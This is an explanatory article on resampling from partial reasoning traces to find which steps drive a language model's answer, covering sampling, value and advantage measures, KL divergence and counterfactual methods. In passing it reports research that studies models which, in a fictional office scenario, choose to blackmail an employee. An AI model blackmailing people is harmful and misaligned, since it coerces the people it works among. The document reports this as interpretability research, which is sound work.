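# Resampling from partial reasoning traces to find what drives a language model's answer

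## Reasoning traces, prefixes and rollouts

Resampling from partial reasoning traces is a method for finding which parts of a language model's written reasoning drive its answer. Many current models, called reasoning models, write pages of working before they answer a question. They restate the problem, try a calculation, then abandon it and try another. A *trace* is the full chain of thought that a model writes in one run before its final answer. To study a trace, a researcher cuts it at some point, has the model continue from the text before the cut many times, and counts how often it reaches each answer. The researcher repeats this at successive cuts. If the counts change sharply between two neighbouring cuts, the text between them probably influenced the answer.

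All of this depends on a language model's output being partly random, so the randomness needs explaining first.

### Sampling and temperature

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given a text, it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example in which only four tokens can follow the words "So long and thanks for". The logits 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 44%, 33%, 15% and 8%. The software draws one token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until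 it draws a special token that marks the end.

Temperature controls how evenly probability is spread across the possible next tokens. The software divides every logit by the temperature before applying the softmax, so a temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from 44% to 59%, and at 0.1 it reaches 95%. At 10, the four tokens are almost equally likely, with probabilities between 23% and 27%. By convention, a temperature of zero means always taking the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. Resampling studies tend to use temperatures between 0 and 1. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) uses 0.6, and *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) uses 0.7. Both also set top-p to 0.95, which restricts each draw to the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities total at least 95%.

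One draw usually matters little, but a trace contains thousands of them. The responses in *Thought Anchors* averaged 4,208 tokens. Even if every token in such a response had a 99% chance of coming up, the chance that a second run would reproduce it word for word would be below one in a billion billion. Most of the variation is harmless, such as "so" in place of "therefore", but some can change the answer. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that has to name the current British head of state. After it writes "The current year is", the next token may be 2021, which leads it to name Queen Elizabeth, or 2024, which leads it to name King Charles. In mathematics, identical prompts lead to different answers often enough that Bogdan and colleagues could pick out ten hard problems that their model, a 14-billion-parameter distillation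 of DeepSeek's R1, solved in between 25% and 75% of attempts.

Some variation remains even at temperature zero, which should in theory remove it. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 engineering post from Thinking Machines, attributes this to arithmetic. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the order of the additions depends on the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is. If two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and the text diverges from there. This variation is a nuisance for resampling and can't replace real sampling. Resampling counts how often continuations differ, and at temperature zero nearly all continuations from a given point would be the same text.

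### Steps, prefixes, rollouts and value

A study starts from one trace, the *base trace*, and cuts it into *steps*. A step can be a single token, as in the work of Bigelow and colleagues, or a sentence, as in *Thought Anchors*. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) cut at every blank line, so their steps are closer to paragraphs. Bogdan and colleagues defend the sentence as a compromise because it is more coherent than a token and less likely than a paragraph to combine several reasoning moves.

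A *prefix* is the prompt plus the trace up to a chosen step. The shortest prefix is the prompt alone. A *rollout* is one continuation sampled from a prefix, including any further reasoning and the final answer. The *answer distribution* at a prefix is the share of its rollouts that end in each answer.

The head-of-state question shows how traces, prefixes and rollouts are related. Suppose the base trace has three steps and ends in "Queen Elizabeth" (answer A), and a researcher samples 100 rollouts from each of four prefixes. The numbers are invented.

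| Prefix ends with | A: Queen Elizabeth | B: King Charles | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt alone | 38% | 60% | 2% |
| Step 1: "The question is about who holds the office now." | 40% | 59% | 1% |
| Step 2: "The current year is 2021." | 95% | 4% | 1% |
| Step 3: "The monarch has reigned since 1952." | 97% | 3% | 0% |

The sentence about the year raises answer A from 40% to 95%. The other two sentences each change it by two points, which is well within the variation expected by chance for samples of this size. A few rollouts still end in King Charles after the text gives the year as 2021, because the model can correct the date later.

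Often a researcher cares about one outcome only and can shrink the whole distribution to a single number. The *value* of a prefix is the probability that a rollout from it ends in the chosen outcome. Du and colleagues write it as V(s) = E[r | s], where s is the prefix and r is 1 if the finished rollout has the chosen outcome and 0 if it does not. Computing that expectation exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of every possible continuation, which is hopeless for long texts. The estimate is simply the average of r over N rollouts:

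V̂(s) = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N) / N

With 95 hits in 100 rollouts, the estimate is 0.95.

A value is defined for a particular outcome. Right after "The current year is 2021", the value is 0.95 for the base trace's own answer and 0.04 for the correct answer, King Charles. Du and colleagues use the base trace's own answer for most of their analyses because they want to know what led to the model's behavior, and they use correctness when studying how well the model performs. The simplest measure of a step's effect is the value after the step minus the value before it, but there are several other measures, and they can disagree.

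### What a single trace leaves out

In the base trace, the reasoning is that the question is about the present, the year is 2021, and the monarch has reigned since 1952, so the answer is Queen Elizabeth. This reads like an explanation. A reader who had only this trace would naturally conclude that the wrong date produced the wrong answer, and given the table above, they would be right.

A different model, trained mostly on text from before 2022, might answer "Queen Elizabeth" in 97 of 100 rollouts from the prompt alone, and in 97 of 100 from each later prefix. It could write the same trace, word for word. Here the sentence about the year had no effect, because the answer was nearly certain before the reasoning began. The two models differ in what they would have written if the sampling had gone differently, which a reader cannot learn from the one trace they share.

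Macar and colleagues argue for resampling because a prompt defines a distribution over reasoning traces, and any one trace is a single draw from it. Each pass through the network is a fixed calculation that gives the probabilities for the next token, and a researcher can analyze that calculation. But a reasoning model runs thousands of these passes and picks a token at random after each one, so the same prompt can lead to many different traces. Macar and colleagues also think that averaging over a handful of runs, a common practice in interpretability research, is not enough to support claims about causes.

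The model's confidence at the end of its text doesn't help either because, as Bigelow and colleagues point out, the earlier text largely determines the last few tokens. Once a model has written that the year is 2021 and that the monarch has reigned since 1952, it will assign close to 100% probability to "Elizabeth", however uncertain the answer was before it wrote the token for the year.

Running the whole prompt a hundred times gives the answer distribution for the prompt alone, 38% against 60% in the example, but doesn't show where in the text the answers diverge. Comparing the answers from traces that mention 2021 with the answers from those that don't is unreliable, because the two groups may also differ in their earlier sentences, and those sentences may be what changes the answer. Sampling from a fixed prefix avoids this problem, since all the rollouts share the same text up to the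 cut and differ after it only by chance.

### Why the text is a natural place to intervene

Researchers can also intervene inside a network by altering the numbers that pass between its layers. The written text has an advantage for studying reasoning that runs over thousands of tokens, which *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) explains with a whiteboard analogy. A person stands in a room with a problem on the board. Every ten seconds, their memory resets to what it was when they came in. In each interval, they can read the board and add one word. Anything they work out but don't write down is lost, so the board has to hold all their progress.

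A language model is in much the same position. If S_k is the text after k rounds and M is the model, then

S_{k+1} = S_k ⊕ M(S_k)

where ⊕ means "with the new token added at the end". (M includes the random draw.) Nothing goes into the next round except the text. Models do store some of their internal calculations between tokens to save time, but the store contains only what the model could work out again from the text. Someone who changes a sentence in a prefix has therefore changed the input to every later calculation. The answer may still come out the same, and whether it does is what the rollouts are for.

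The same property makes the experiment easy. In most settings where programs learn by trial and reward, a run can only restart from the beginning. Go and chess are exceptions, because a program can set up any position and play on from there. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, observe that text is another exception, because feeding a model a partial text returns it to the point where that text ends. They estimate the value of that point by averaging over rollouts, as in the formula above, and use the result to train the model.

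Re-feeding a prefix does not perfectly restore the model's internal state. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) compared continuations from a re-fed prefix with continuations from the internal state the model had passed through, and found the same rounding effects that disturb sampling at temperature zero. The errors appear to average out around zero, so a figure pooled over many positions is largely reliable, but an estimate for one token from a few rollouts is much less so.

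Levy and colleagues warn that an intervention on the text can show that the text matters to the result, but not what it means. Their example is a program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence from counting problems that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, where each number depends on the ones before it. The program might add ten whenever it writes a number and subtract ten whenever it reads one, so that it writes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24. Changing any of these figures would change the result, but a reader who took them at face value would misunderstand the calculation. Similarly, rollouts can show that a sentence affects the answer without showing that it accurately reports how the model got there. Researchers call such accuracy faithfulness and test for it by other means.

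### Where the idea came from

The method grew out of work on testing models and work on training them. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (July 2023) cut chains of thought short after each sentence and asked the model to answer immediately, to test whether the remaining sentences were useful. They also put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue reasoning from there, which is a rollout from an altered prefix. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (December 2023) used rollouts to label training data without human graders. A "completer" model finished each partial solution to a mathematics problem eight times, and they labeled each step by the share of completions that reached the correct answer or, more crudely, by whether any did. They adapted the idea from Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to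 judge a position by playing it out many times. In 2024 Bigelow and colleagues applied resampling to individual tokens. They fixed one base response, swapped in the likely alternatives at each position, and sampled continuations from each alternative. In 2025 Bogdan and colleagues applied it to individual sentences in the long traces of reasoning models, with 100 rollouts for each sentence, and Macar and colleagues extended the approach from mathematics problems to decisions, such as whether a model in a fictional office blackmails an employee.

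## Deciding which effect of a step to measure

The head-of-state example measured a step's effect by subtracting the value before the step from the value after it. A researcher could also compare the step with a different step in its place, compare it with rollouts in which its content never comes up, or stop the model right after the step and check whether its immediate answer has changed. For the same step in the same trace, these methods can show anything from almost no effect to a very large one.

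Suppose a model has to count the multiples of 3 from 0 to 99. The correct answer is 34, and a model that forgets about zero gets 33. At a certain prefix in the base trace, the model has a 70% chance of writing step P, "Zero is a multiple of 3 too." Otherwise it writes a different step, Q, such as "99 divided by 3 is 33." The numbers are again invented:

- After P, 90% of rollouts end in 34, which is answer A.
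- After Q, 40% do. Half of the rollouts from Q bring up zero later, and 70% of those reach A. The other half never mention zero, and 10% of those reach A.
- When the researcher makes the model answer at once, it gives A 55% of the time just before P and 60% of the time just after it.

### Four effects of one step

The quickest measure uses forced answers. Bogdan and colleagues interrupted their model at each sentence, added the words "Therefore, the final answer is" and an open answer box, and repeated this 100 times at each position. They compared the answers from just before a sentence with those from just after it. If F(s) is the share of forced answers at prefix s that are A, and ⊕ again means "with this text added at the end", the effect of P is F(s ⊕ P) − F(s) = 0.60 − 0.55 = 0.05. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) use a similar measure in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*. They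 read the model's logits for the answer at the end of each step and use them to estimate the step's causal importance.

A forced answer shows what the model can do without any more reasoning. That makes it a poor guide to steps whose benefit comes later, as Bogdan and colleagues point out. Suppose the model needs some late calculation to get the right answer, and almost always carries it out. Forced answers will be wrong at every position before the calculation, so an earlier step that put the model on the right path gets no credit. In one of their traces, the sentence that turned the model towards a successful method sharply raised the accuracy of rollouts, and forced answers missed it. (Researchers also use forced answers to track a model's confidence, for which this is less of a drawback.)

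Advantage takes the later reasoning into account. It is the change in value from the head-of-state example. Du and colleagues borrow the name from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Before P, the model might write either step, so the value is 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.75. The advantage of P is V(s ⊕ P) − V(s) = 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15. Bogdan and colleagues call the same comparison "resampling importance", but they express it as a KL divergence.

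They also saw a weakness in it. It largely compares P with itself, because 70% of the rollouts that start just before P produce P again. Their *counterfactual importance* keeps only the rollouts whose first new sentence differs in meaning from the original. In the example, these rollouts begin with Q, so the effect becomes V(s ⊕ P) − V(s ⊕ Q) = 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50.

Researchers have to decide when two sentences count as different in meaning. Bogdan and colleagues used a small language model to convert each sentence into a list of numbers. They counted two sentences as different if their cosine similarity, which measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction, was below 0.8. They chose 0.8 because it was the median similarity between the original sentences and their replacements. About half of the replacements in their data therefore count as different, however much the replacements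 vary overall.

Even the rollouts that begin with Q often bring up zero later. Macar and colleagues therefore define the content-absent effect, which also requires every later sentence to differ in meaning from the original. They obtain these rollouts by resampling again whenever the content comes back. In the example, the effect is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80.

| Measure | Compares rollouts or answers after P with | Formula | Effect of P |
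|---|---|---|---|
| Forced-answer change | immediate answers before P | F(s ⊕ P) − F(s) | 0.05 |
| Advantage | rollouts from before P | V(s ⊕ P) − V(s) | 0.15 |
| Counterfactual importance | rollouts from Q | V(s ⊕ P) − V(s ⊕ Q) | 0.50 |
| Content-absent effect | rollouts from Q that never mention zero | V(s ⊕ P) − V(s ⊕ Q, content absent) | 0.80 |

Advantage and counterfactual importance can be interpreted as causal effects. At a fixed prefix, only a random draw decides whether the model writes P or Q, so the two groups of rollouts otherwise start out alike. Pan, Gürtler and colleagues (2021) explain in *Direct Advantage Estimation* that when a reinforcement learning agent's situation is fully visible, no hidden factor can influence both its action and the result, so simple averages give causal effects. This applies to a language model because its situation is its text, all of which the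 researcher has.

The content-absent effect needs more care, because if the researcher discards every rollout that mentions zero, the remaining ones may be unusual in other ways. Perhaps the model tends to leave out zero when it reasons only briefly, and brief rollouts contain more mistakes of every kind. Some of the gap between 70% and 10% would then come from the brief reasoning. Redrawing only the sentence that mentions zero, each time one appears, reduces this problem because the text before that sentence stays the same.

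### Advantage and necessity

A short derivation explains why advantage is so much smaller than counterfactual importance here. Let p be the probability that the model writes P. The value before the step is an average over what the model might write next:

V(s) = p × V(s ⊕ P) + (1 − p) × V(s ⊕ Q)

Subtracting this from V(s ⊕ P) gives

advantage = (1 − p) × [V(s ⊕ P) − V(s ⊕ Q)]

The advantage is therefore the counterfactual importance multiplied by the probability that the model would have written something else. In the example, that is 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.15. (The formula assumes that a reworded version of P leads to the same answers as P itself.) If the difference between P and Q stays at 0.50 and only p changes, the advantage changes a great deal:

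| Probability that the model writes P | Counterfactual importance | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 99% | 0.50 | 0.005 |

A step that the model almost always writes has almost no advantage, however much the answer depends on it. In a toy example from Pan and colleagues, a program chooses between "up", which earns one point, and "down", which earns nothing. The advantage of going up is 1 minus the probability of going up, so it is close to zero for a program that nearly always goes up, even though going up still earns one point more than going down. They interpret advantage as comparing an action with "what would have happened normally", so the advantages of all the possible next steps, weighted by their probabilities, average to zero. In the counting example, Q has an advantage of 0.40 − 0.75 = −0.35, and the weighted average is 0.7 × 0.15 − 0.3 × 0.35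 = 0.

Du and colleagues defend this property with the example of a strong model evaluating a Boolean expression. Suppose the expression is "(not true) or (true and true)". The model writes that "true and true" is true, then concludes that the whole expression is true. If it had written that "true and true" is false, it would probably have got the final answer wrong, so the step is logically necessary. But the model reaches the correct answer when resampled from any point in the trace, so the value is 1 both before and after the step, and the advantage is zero. Du and colleagues think zero is the right number because the model's answer was already predictable before the step. They add that advantage is most informative on problems at the edge of a model's ability, where the outcome is uncertain and people most want to know which steps led to success or failure.

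The derivation shows that the two measures can disagree in this case only if the model almost never writes a different step. If the value before the step is exactly 1, every step the model might write there leads to the correct answer, so counterfactual importance is zero too. Suppose the model writes the correct subexpression 99% of the time and then always answers correctly, but answers correctly only half the time when it writes something else. Counterfactual importance is then 0.50 and the advantage is 0.005. Only about one rollout in a hundred shows what happens without the step, and an estimate from so few rollouts is very noisy, which is partly why Du and colleagues object to counterfactual importance. If the model never writes anything different, resampling can't measure necessity at all, and the researcher has to supply a replacement step.

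Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, do supply one. They start from a trace that reaches the correct answer, replace one step with an altered version, let a model write the rest, and repeat this k times. A second model scores the new versions on coherence, logic and the final answer, and the step's score is 1 minus their average score. They also require the new text to avoid the original step's content, which makes their comparison closer to the content-absent effect than to counterfactual importance. They delete steps with low scores because the model can do without them.

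Pruning a trace is a good reason to measure necessity. Deleting every step with zero advantage from the Boolean trace would delete the whole calculation. When Yu and colleagues pruned by necessity, the traces of Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct on grade-school mathematics problems shrank from an average of 113.8 tokens to 26.6, and accuracy rose from 90% to 97%. On hard competition problems, there was little to remove, and the average length fell only from 531.3 tokens to 522.7. The procedure uses the known correct answer, so the gain in accuracy doesn't mean that the model became better at reasoning by itself.

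The result depends on what replaces the step. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) substitutes a corrupted or incompatible step and lets the model respond freely, so a low score means that the model often recovers from the bad step. On ten questions, pruning by this score raised the average necessity of the remaining steps from 0.41 to 0.88. But a model that can recover from a false step may still need the true one. For example, it may notice "true and true is false" and correct it at once, yet make a mistake if the step is missing.

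Which measure is better depends on what someone wants to find out. An investigator of a warehouse fire looks for the dropped cigarette and takes the oxygen for granted, but an engineer designing a system to put out fires may care mostly about the oxygen. Similarly, advantage is suited to finding where a trace departed from the model's usual course, while counterfactual importance is better for finding what the answer depends on, including steps the model rarely leaves out.

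### Which outcome and which distance

The two usual outcomes to measure, the correct answer and the base trace's own answer, are the same in the counting example, but they can give quite different results when the base trace is wrong. For example, a step might raise the share of rollouts that reach the trace's own wrong answer from 30% to 60% by drawing them away from a second wrong answer, while the correct answer stays at 20%. The step's advantage is then 0.30 towards the trace's own answer and zero towards the correct one, so it explains much about why the model gave that answer but not why it missed the correct one.

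The choice also determines what the advantages add up to. Each step's advantage is the change in value from one prefix to the next, so the advantages along a trace sum to the final value minus the value at the prompt. In the head-of-state example, the advantages were 0.02, 0.55 and 0.02, which sum to 0.59, the rise from 38% to 97%. When the outcome is the trace's own answer, the final value is normally close to 1. If that answer was already 95% likely at the prompt, the advantages sum to only about 0.05, although they can include large rises and falls that cancel out. Counterfactual importance scores don't add up in this way, because each step has its own comparison group.

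The researcher also has to choose how to measure the distance between two answer distributions. The formulas above use a signed difference, which is the probability of A with the step minus the probability without it. Bogdan and colleagues use KL divergence instead, and so do Macar and colleagues when they score the importance of sentences in their blackmail study. If R is the answer distribution without the step and S is the distribution with it, then

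D_KL(R ‖ S) = Σ R(a) × ln(R(a) / S(a))

where the sum runs over all answers a. In their notation, Sᵢ is the original sentence, Tⱼ is the sentence at position j of a new rollout, and ≉ means "differs in meaning from". Resampling importance takes R from all rollouts that start before Sᵢ. Counterfactual importance takes R from those with Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ, and the content-absent effect takes it from those with Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for every j ≥ i. S is always the distribution from rollouts that keep Sᵢ.

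For counterfactual importance in the example, R gives 40% to A and 60% to the wrong answer, and S gives them 90% and 10%. The divergence is 0.40 × ln(0.40/0.90) + 0.60 × ln(0.60/0.10) = −0.324 + 1.075 = 0.751. The same calculation for the other measures gives:

| Measure | A without P | A with P | Signed difference | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced-answer importance | 55% | 60% | 0.05 | 0.005 |
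| Resampling importance | 75% | 90% | 0.15 | 0.092 |
| Counterfactual importance | 40% | 90% | 0.50 | 0.751 |
| Content-absent effect | 10% | 90% | 0.80 | 1.758 |

KL divergence makes large effects look larger relative to small ones than a signed difference does. Counterfactual importance is about three times the advantage when both are signed differences, but about eight times resampling importance when both are KL divergences. KL divergence also gives more weight to changes near certainty. A rise from 94% to 99% produces a divergence of 0.059, about twelve times that of a rise from 50% to 55%. The order of the two distributions also matters. Swapping R and S in the calculation above gives 0.551 instead of 0.751. If an answer appears in the rollouts without the step but never in those with it, the estimate is infinite unless the researcher adjusts the counts.

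Du and colleagues have two further objections. A divergence is never negative, so it can't show whether a step moved the model towards an answer or away from it. It can also be large because of changes in answers that nobody is asking about. Suppose answer A stays at 50% while one wrong answer falls from 40% to 10% and another rises from 10% to 40%. The signed difference for A is zero, but the divergence is 0.416. Whether this is a fault depends on the question, because the step did change which wrong answer the model tends to give. Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions, is also above zero here, at 0.30. It doesn't show direction either, but it always lies between 0 and 1, doesn't depend on the order of the distributions, and equals the size of the signed difference when there are only two answers.

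There is little reason to use a divergence in those two-answer cases. Macar and colleagues switched to a signed difference when they studied a model that decides whether to interview a job candidate, because the decision was yes or no. Their formula takes the probability of "yes" after a sentence minus the probability before it, which is an advantage, and averages it over many similar sentences. Their importance scores for the blackmail sentences use a different distance and a different comparison group, so anyone comparing the two results has to account for both differences.

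The relation between advantage and counterfactual importance partly holds for divergences too. KL divergence is convex, so mixing P rollouts into the comparison group shrinks the divergence at least in proportion. With exact probabilities, resampling importance is therefore at most (1 − p) times counterfactual importance. In the example, the limit is 0.3 × 0.751 = 0.225, and the actual figure is 0.092. Bogdan and colleagues suggest that resampling importance may overestimate the importance of steps that often recur in similar form, but the bound means that any overestimate has to come from sampling noise or from rewordings that lead to different answers.

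### Total and direct effects

Suppose that P causes the model to write next, "So I need to add one to 33," which leads straight to 34. A researcher who swapped P for Q but kept this later sentence would probably still get 34, and might wrongly conclude that P had no effect.

The *total effect* of a step includes its effect through everything the model writes afterwards. The *direct effect* is what remains when the later text stays the same. Rollouts measure total effects because the model generates new text after the cut. Forcing an answer comes closer to measuring a direct effect because it leaves no later reasoning for the step to influence. This is one reason the two methods can rank steps so differently. In the traces that Bogdan and colleagues studied, sentences that carried out calculations had the largest effects on forced answers, while sentences that made plans or expressed doubt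 had the highest counterfactual importance.

To map direct links between sentences, Bogdan and colleagues kept the text the same but stopped all later tokens from attending to one sentence. They then measured how much the model's predictions for each later sentence changed. The method assumes that the model still behaves normally when part of its text is hidden this way, which they list as a limitation.

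Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, measured both total and direct effects by regenerating text. They had models invent people for a census, listing each person's sex and later their marital status, occupation, income and other details. To measure the total effect of sex on income, they changed the person's sex and had the model rewrite everything after it. To measure the direct effect, they made the same change but kept the details between sex and income, and had the model rewrite the text from income onwards. With Llama 3 8B-Instruct, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell after the change, and most women's stayed the same or rose. This held for both effects, but the total effect varied more from person to person, as one would expect if changing someone's sex can also change their occupation.

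Keeping later text fixed can make a reasoning trace incoherent. "So I need to add one to 33" makes sense after P but may not after Q, leaving the model to continue from text it would almost never have written. Measuring the total effect avoids this problem, but it doesn't show which later sentences carried the effect to the answer.

### Average effects and what would have happened in this run

In the base trace, the model wrote P and answered 34. In rollouts, 90% of runs reach 34 after P and 40% after Q. These rates don't establish that the model would have answered 33 in the base trace without P, because each run uses separate random draws and no run shows what the same draws would have produced after the other step.

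*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) explains the difference using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal reasoning. The lowest level, association, concerns which things occur together. The next, intervention, concerns what happens when someone changes something. The highest, the counterfactual, concerns what would have happened in a past case if one thing had been different. Ravfogel and colleagues criticize research on language models for often using these terms loosely. By their standard, the "counterfactual importance" of Bogdan and colleagues is at the level of intervention.

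Some information about the same run can still be recovered. Think of all the randomness that remains after the step as settled in advance. Each possible setting of it leads to some answer after P and some answer after Q. Let c be the share of settings that lead to A after Q but not after P. The two known percentages determine everything else:

| | A after Q | Not A after Q | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
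| A after P | 0.4 − c | 0.5 + c | 0.9 |
| Not A after P | c | 0.1 − c | 0.1 |
| Total | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

No share can be negative, so c lies between 0 and 0.1. The probability that P leads to A where Q would not is 0.5 + c, which lies between 0.5 and 0.6. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper that first appeared in 2000, give the general rule. If y is the probability of the outcome with the cause and y′ is the probability without it, then

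max(0, y − y′) ≤ P(outcome with the cause and not without it) ≤ min(y, 1 − y′)

Experimental averages alone cannot narrow this range. If a run is already known to contain P and end in A, the probability that Q would have prevented A is between 56% and 67%, which is the range divided by 0.9.

The range is narrow here because the effect is large and A is nearly certain after P. If 50% of rollouts reached A after either step, the average effect would be zero, and the probability that P leads to A where Q would not could be anything from 0 to 0.5. A step with no average effect might make no difference in any run, or it might change the answer in every run, toward A in half of them and away from A in the other half.

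Yu and colleagues get a single number only when the original chain yields the correct answer with certainty. They prove that the probability then equals 1 minus the success rate after the replacement. This condition is plausible for a complete chain, whose last lines almost state the answer, but it is false for P alone, which leads to A only 90% of the time. Applying their formula to P and Q anyway would give 1 − 0.40 = 0.60, the top of the range.

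To get a single number without such a condition, a researcher has to specify how the random draws work. Suppose one random number u between 0 and 1 decides the rest of the run, and the answer after P is A whenever u is below 0.9. If the answer after Q is A when u is below 0.4, then P leads to A where Q would not when u is between 0.4 and 0.9, which has probability 0.5. If the answer after Q is instead A when u is above 0.6, this happens when u is below 0.6, which has probability 0.6. Resampling cannot distinguish the two rules because both give A in 90% of rollouts after P and 40% after Q.

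Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, proposed a rule for settling such cases. They were studying medical treatment, where people may ask whether a patient who died would have lived under a different policy. Their rule uses the Gumbel-max trick, in which the software chooses among options by adding a separate random number to each option's logit and picking the highest total. If the random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, which has a lopsided bell shape, each option is picked with exactly the probability the softmax function gives it. Because the random numbers are separate from the model's calculation, one can change the calculation and reuse the same random numbers.

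Chatzi and colleagues applied this to language models. They record the state of the random number generator for each token, change part of the text, and generate the rest with the same random numbers. In their example, a model says that its favorite color is blue and that "It is the color of the sea." If someone changes "blue" to "purple" and resamples in the ordinary way, the model may continue with "Thanks for asking." With the original random numbers, it continues with "It is the color of lavender." In a test on 2,000 questions with two models, reusing the random numbers kept the text closer to the original than fresh sampling did. When nobody has recorded the random numbers, Ravfogel and colleagues draw numbers that could have produced the observed text. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses recorded numbers to rewrite student essays for a different target score while keeping them similar to the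 originals.

For the counting example, a researcher could run many sets of random numbers through both P and Q and count how often P alone leads to A. This would give one figure between 0.5 and 0.6, but it would depend on an assumption that no data can test. With Gumbel-max, the assumption is that draws are stable, meaning that if the model chose a token and a change in the text made that token relatively more likely, the model would still have chosen it. Oberst and Sontag prove that with only two options, a change that favors an outcome then never prevents it. If the rest of the run were a single draw between A and not-A, c would be zero and the figure would be 0.5. But a real run contains thousands of draws, and stability for each token doesn't guarantee stability for the final answer, because one changed token can change the text that follows.

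Stability is a plausible but optional assumption. Ravfogel and colleagues justify Gumbel-max by its simplicity and its long use in models of human decision-making, and they acknowledge other natural options. Chatzi and colleagues cite work arguing that whether stability is appropriate depends on the application. They also note that stability is no longer guaranteed under top-p sampling, which both *Thought Anchors* and *Thought Branches* use.

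A deeper problem is that the random numbers belong to tokens, and the same token can mean different things in different texts. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an adventure game. A model meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. If the bear is replaced with a lion, option 2 is to confront the animal. Replaying the random numbers makes the model more likely to pick option 2 again, even though that is now the reckless choice. Pona and colleagues propose carrying over the meaning of the choice, in this case caution, and then finding the options in the new scene that fit it. This requires first deciding which meanings to carry over. In the counting example, one could keep either the model's general carefulness or its tendency to remember special cases the same after P and after Q, and these might lead to different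 conclusions about whether it would have remembered zero.

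## Generating the rollouts

A resampling study begins with a question on which the model's answers vary. The researcher records a base trace, cuts it into steps, samples rollouts from each prefix and identifies each rollout's answer. The choices at each stage limit what the study can find, and some mistakes spoil the data without making it look unusual.

### Choosing problems and base traces

If a model gives the same answer in every run, the answer distribution barely changes from one prefix to the next, and there is nothing to explain. Most researchers therefore screen their problems. Bogdan and colleagues ran their model ten times on each of 1,000 mathematics problems to find the ten they used. For a study of job applications, Macar and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B 100 times on each prompt in an existing set and kept eight prompts, on which the model chose to interview the candidate 46% of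 the time on average. Du and colleagues took 30 problems from each of six mathematics benchmarks without screening by outcome, which let them see how often no step changes the answer much. This was more common on the easier benchmarks.

Results from screened problems apply only to questions that the model answers correctly on some attempts and not others. Screening with few attempts per problem also selects some of the wrong problems. A model that solves a problem 90% of the time still has a 7% chance of solving it seven times or fewer in ten attempts, so if several hundred of the 1,000 problems were that easy, dozens of them would look uncertain. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) added four attempts to each of 148 sets of four in which one to three had succeeded. Only 55 sets then had three to five successes out of eight, while another 55 had two or fewer and 38 had six or more.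 Running the shortlisted problems again removes most of the mistakes and takes little compute.

Researchers must also choose which traces to study. Bigelow and colleagues used greedy decoding, which gives one reproducible response per question, though perhaps not a typical one. Bogdan and colleagues sampled one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem, 20 traces in all. For their blackmail study, Macar and colleagues collected 20 traces from each of four models, all ending in blackmail. Choosing traces by outcome makes sense for studying how a model reaches that outcome, but such traces can't show how the model usually reasons.

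Macar and colleagues used a very different design for the job applications. They generated 500 base traces for each résumé and each version of the candidate's name, and sampled only one rollout from each sentence. One rollout reveals almost nothing about a particular sentence, so they grouped similar sentences from different traces and averaged over each group. The averages show the usual effect of a type of sentence, rather than what happened in a few particular traces, which would take many rollouts from each.

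### Cutting the trace

Cutting a trace at every token gives the most detail but takes the most compute. Bogdan and Macar note in a post about their work that a trace usually has 10 to 30 times fewer sentences than tokens. The traces in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences, with about 29 tokens per sentence. Cutting only between sentences can't show which word in a sentence mattered, but a researcher can later cut an interesting sentence more finely.

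Splitting traces into paragraphs doesn't always reduce the computation enough. Du and colleagues split at blank lines, and when their models reasoned at length, each response still had hundreds of steps, sometimes more than 1,000. To save computing time, Du and colleagues left out the 19% of responses that had more than 600 steps. Their results for lengthy reasoning therefore describe the shorter traces, and long traces may well come from harder problems. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) instead samples only at selected checkpoints, because sampling at every token takes too much computation.

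Splitting text into sentences takes some care in mathematics and physics, because a program that cuts at every full stop will split "9.8" in two. The prefix then ends in "9.", and the model may continue with a different number.

### Sampling and reading the answers

At each cut, the researcher gives the model the exact prefix and lets it continue with the same settings that produced the base trace, including temperature and top-p. If the base trace was sampled at temperature 0.6 and the rollouts at 1.0, the rollouts will show how a more random version of the model would have continued.

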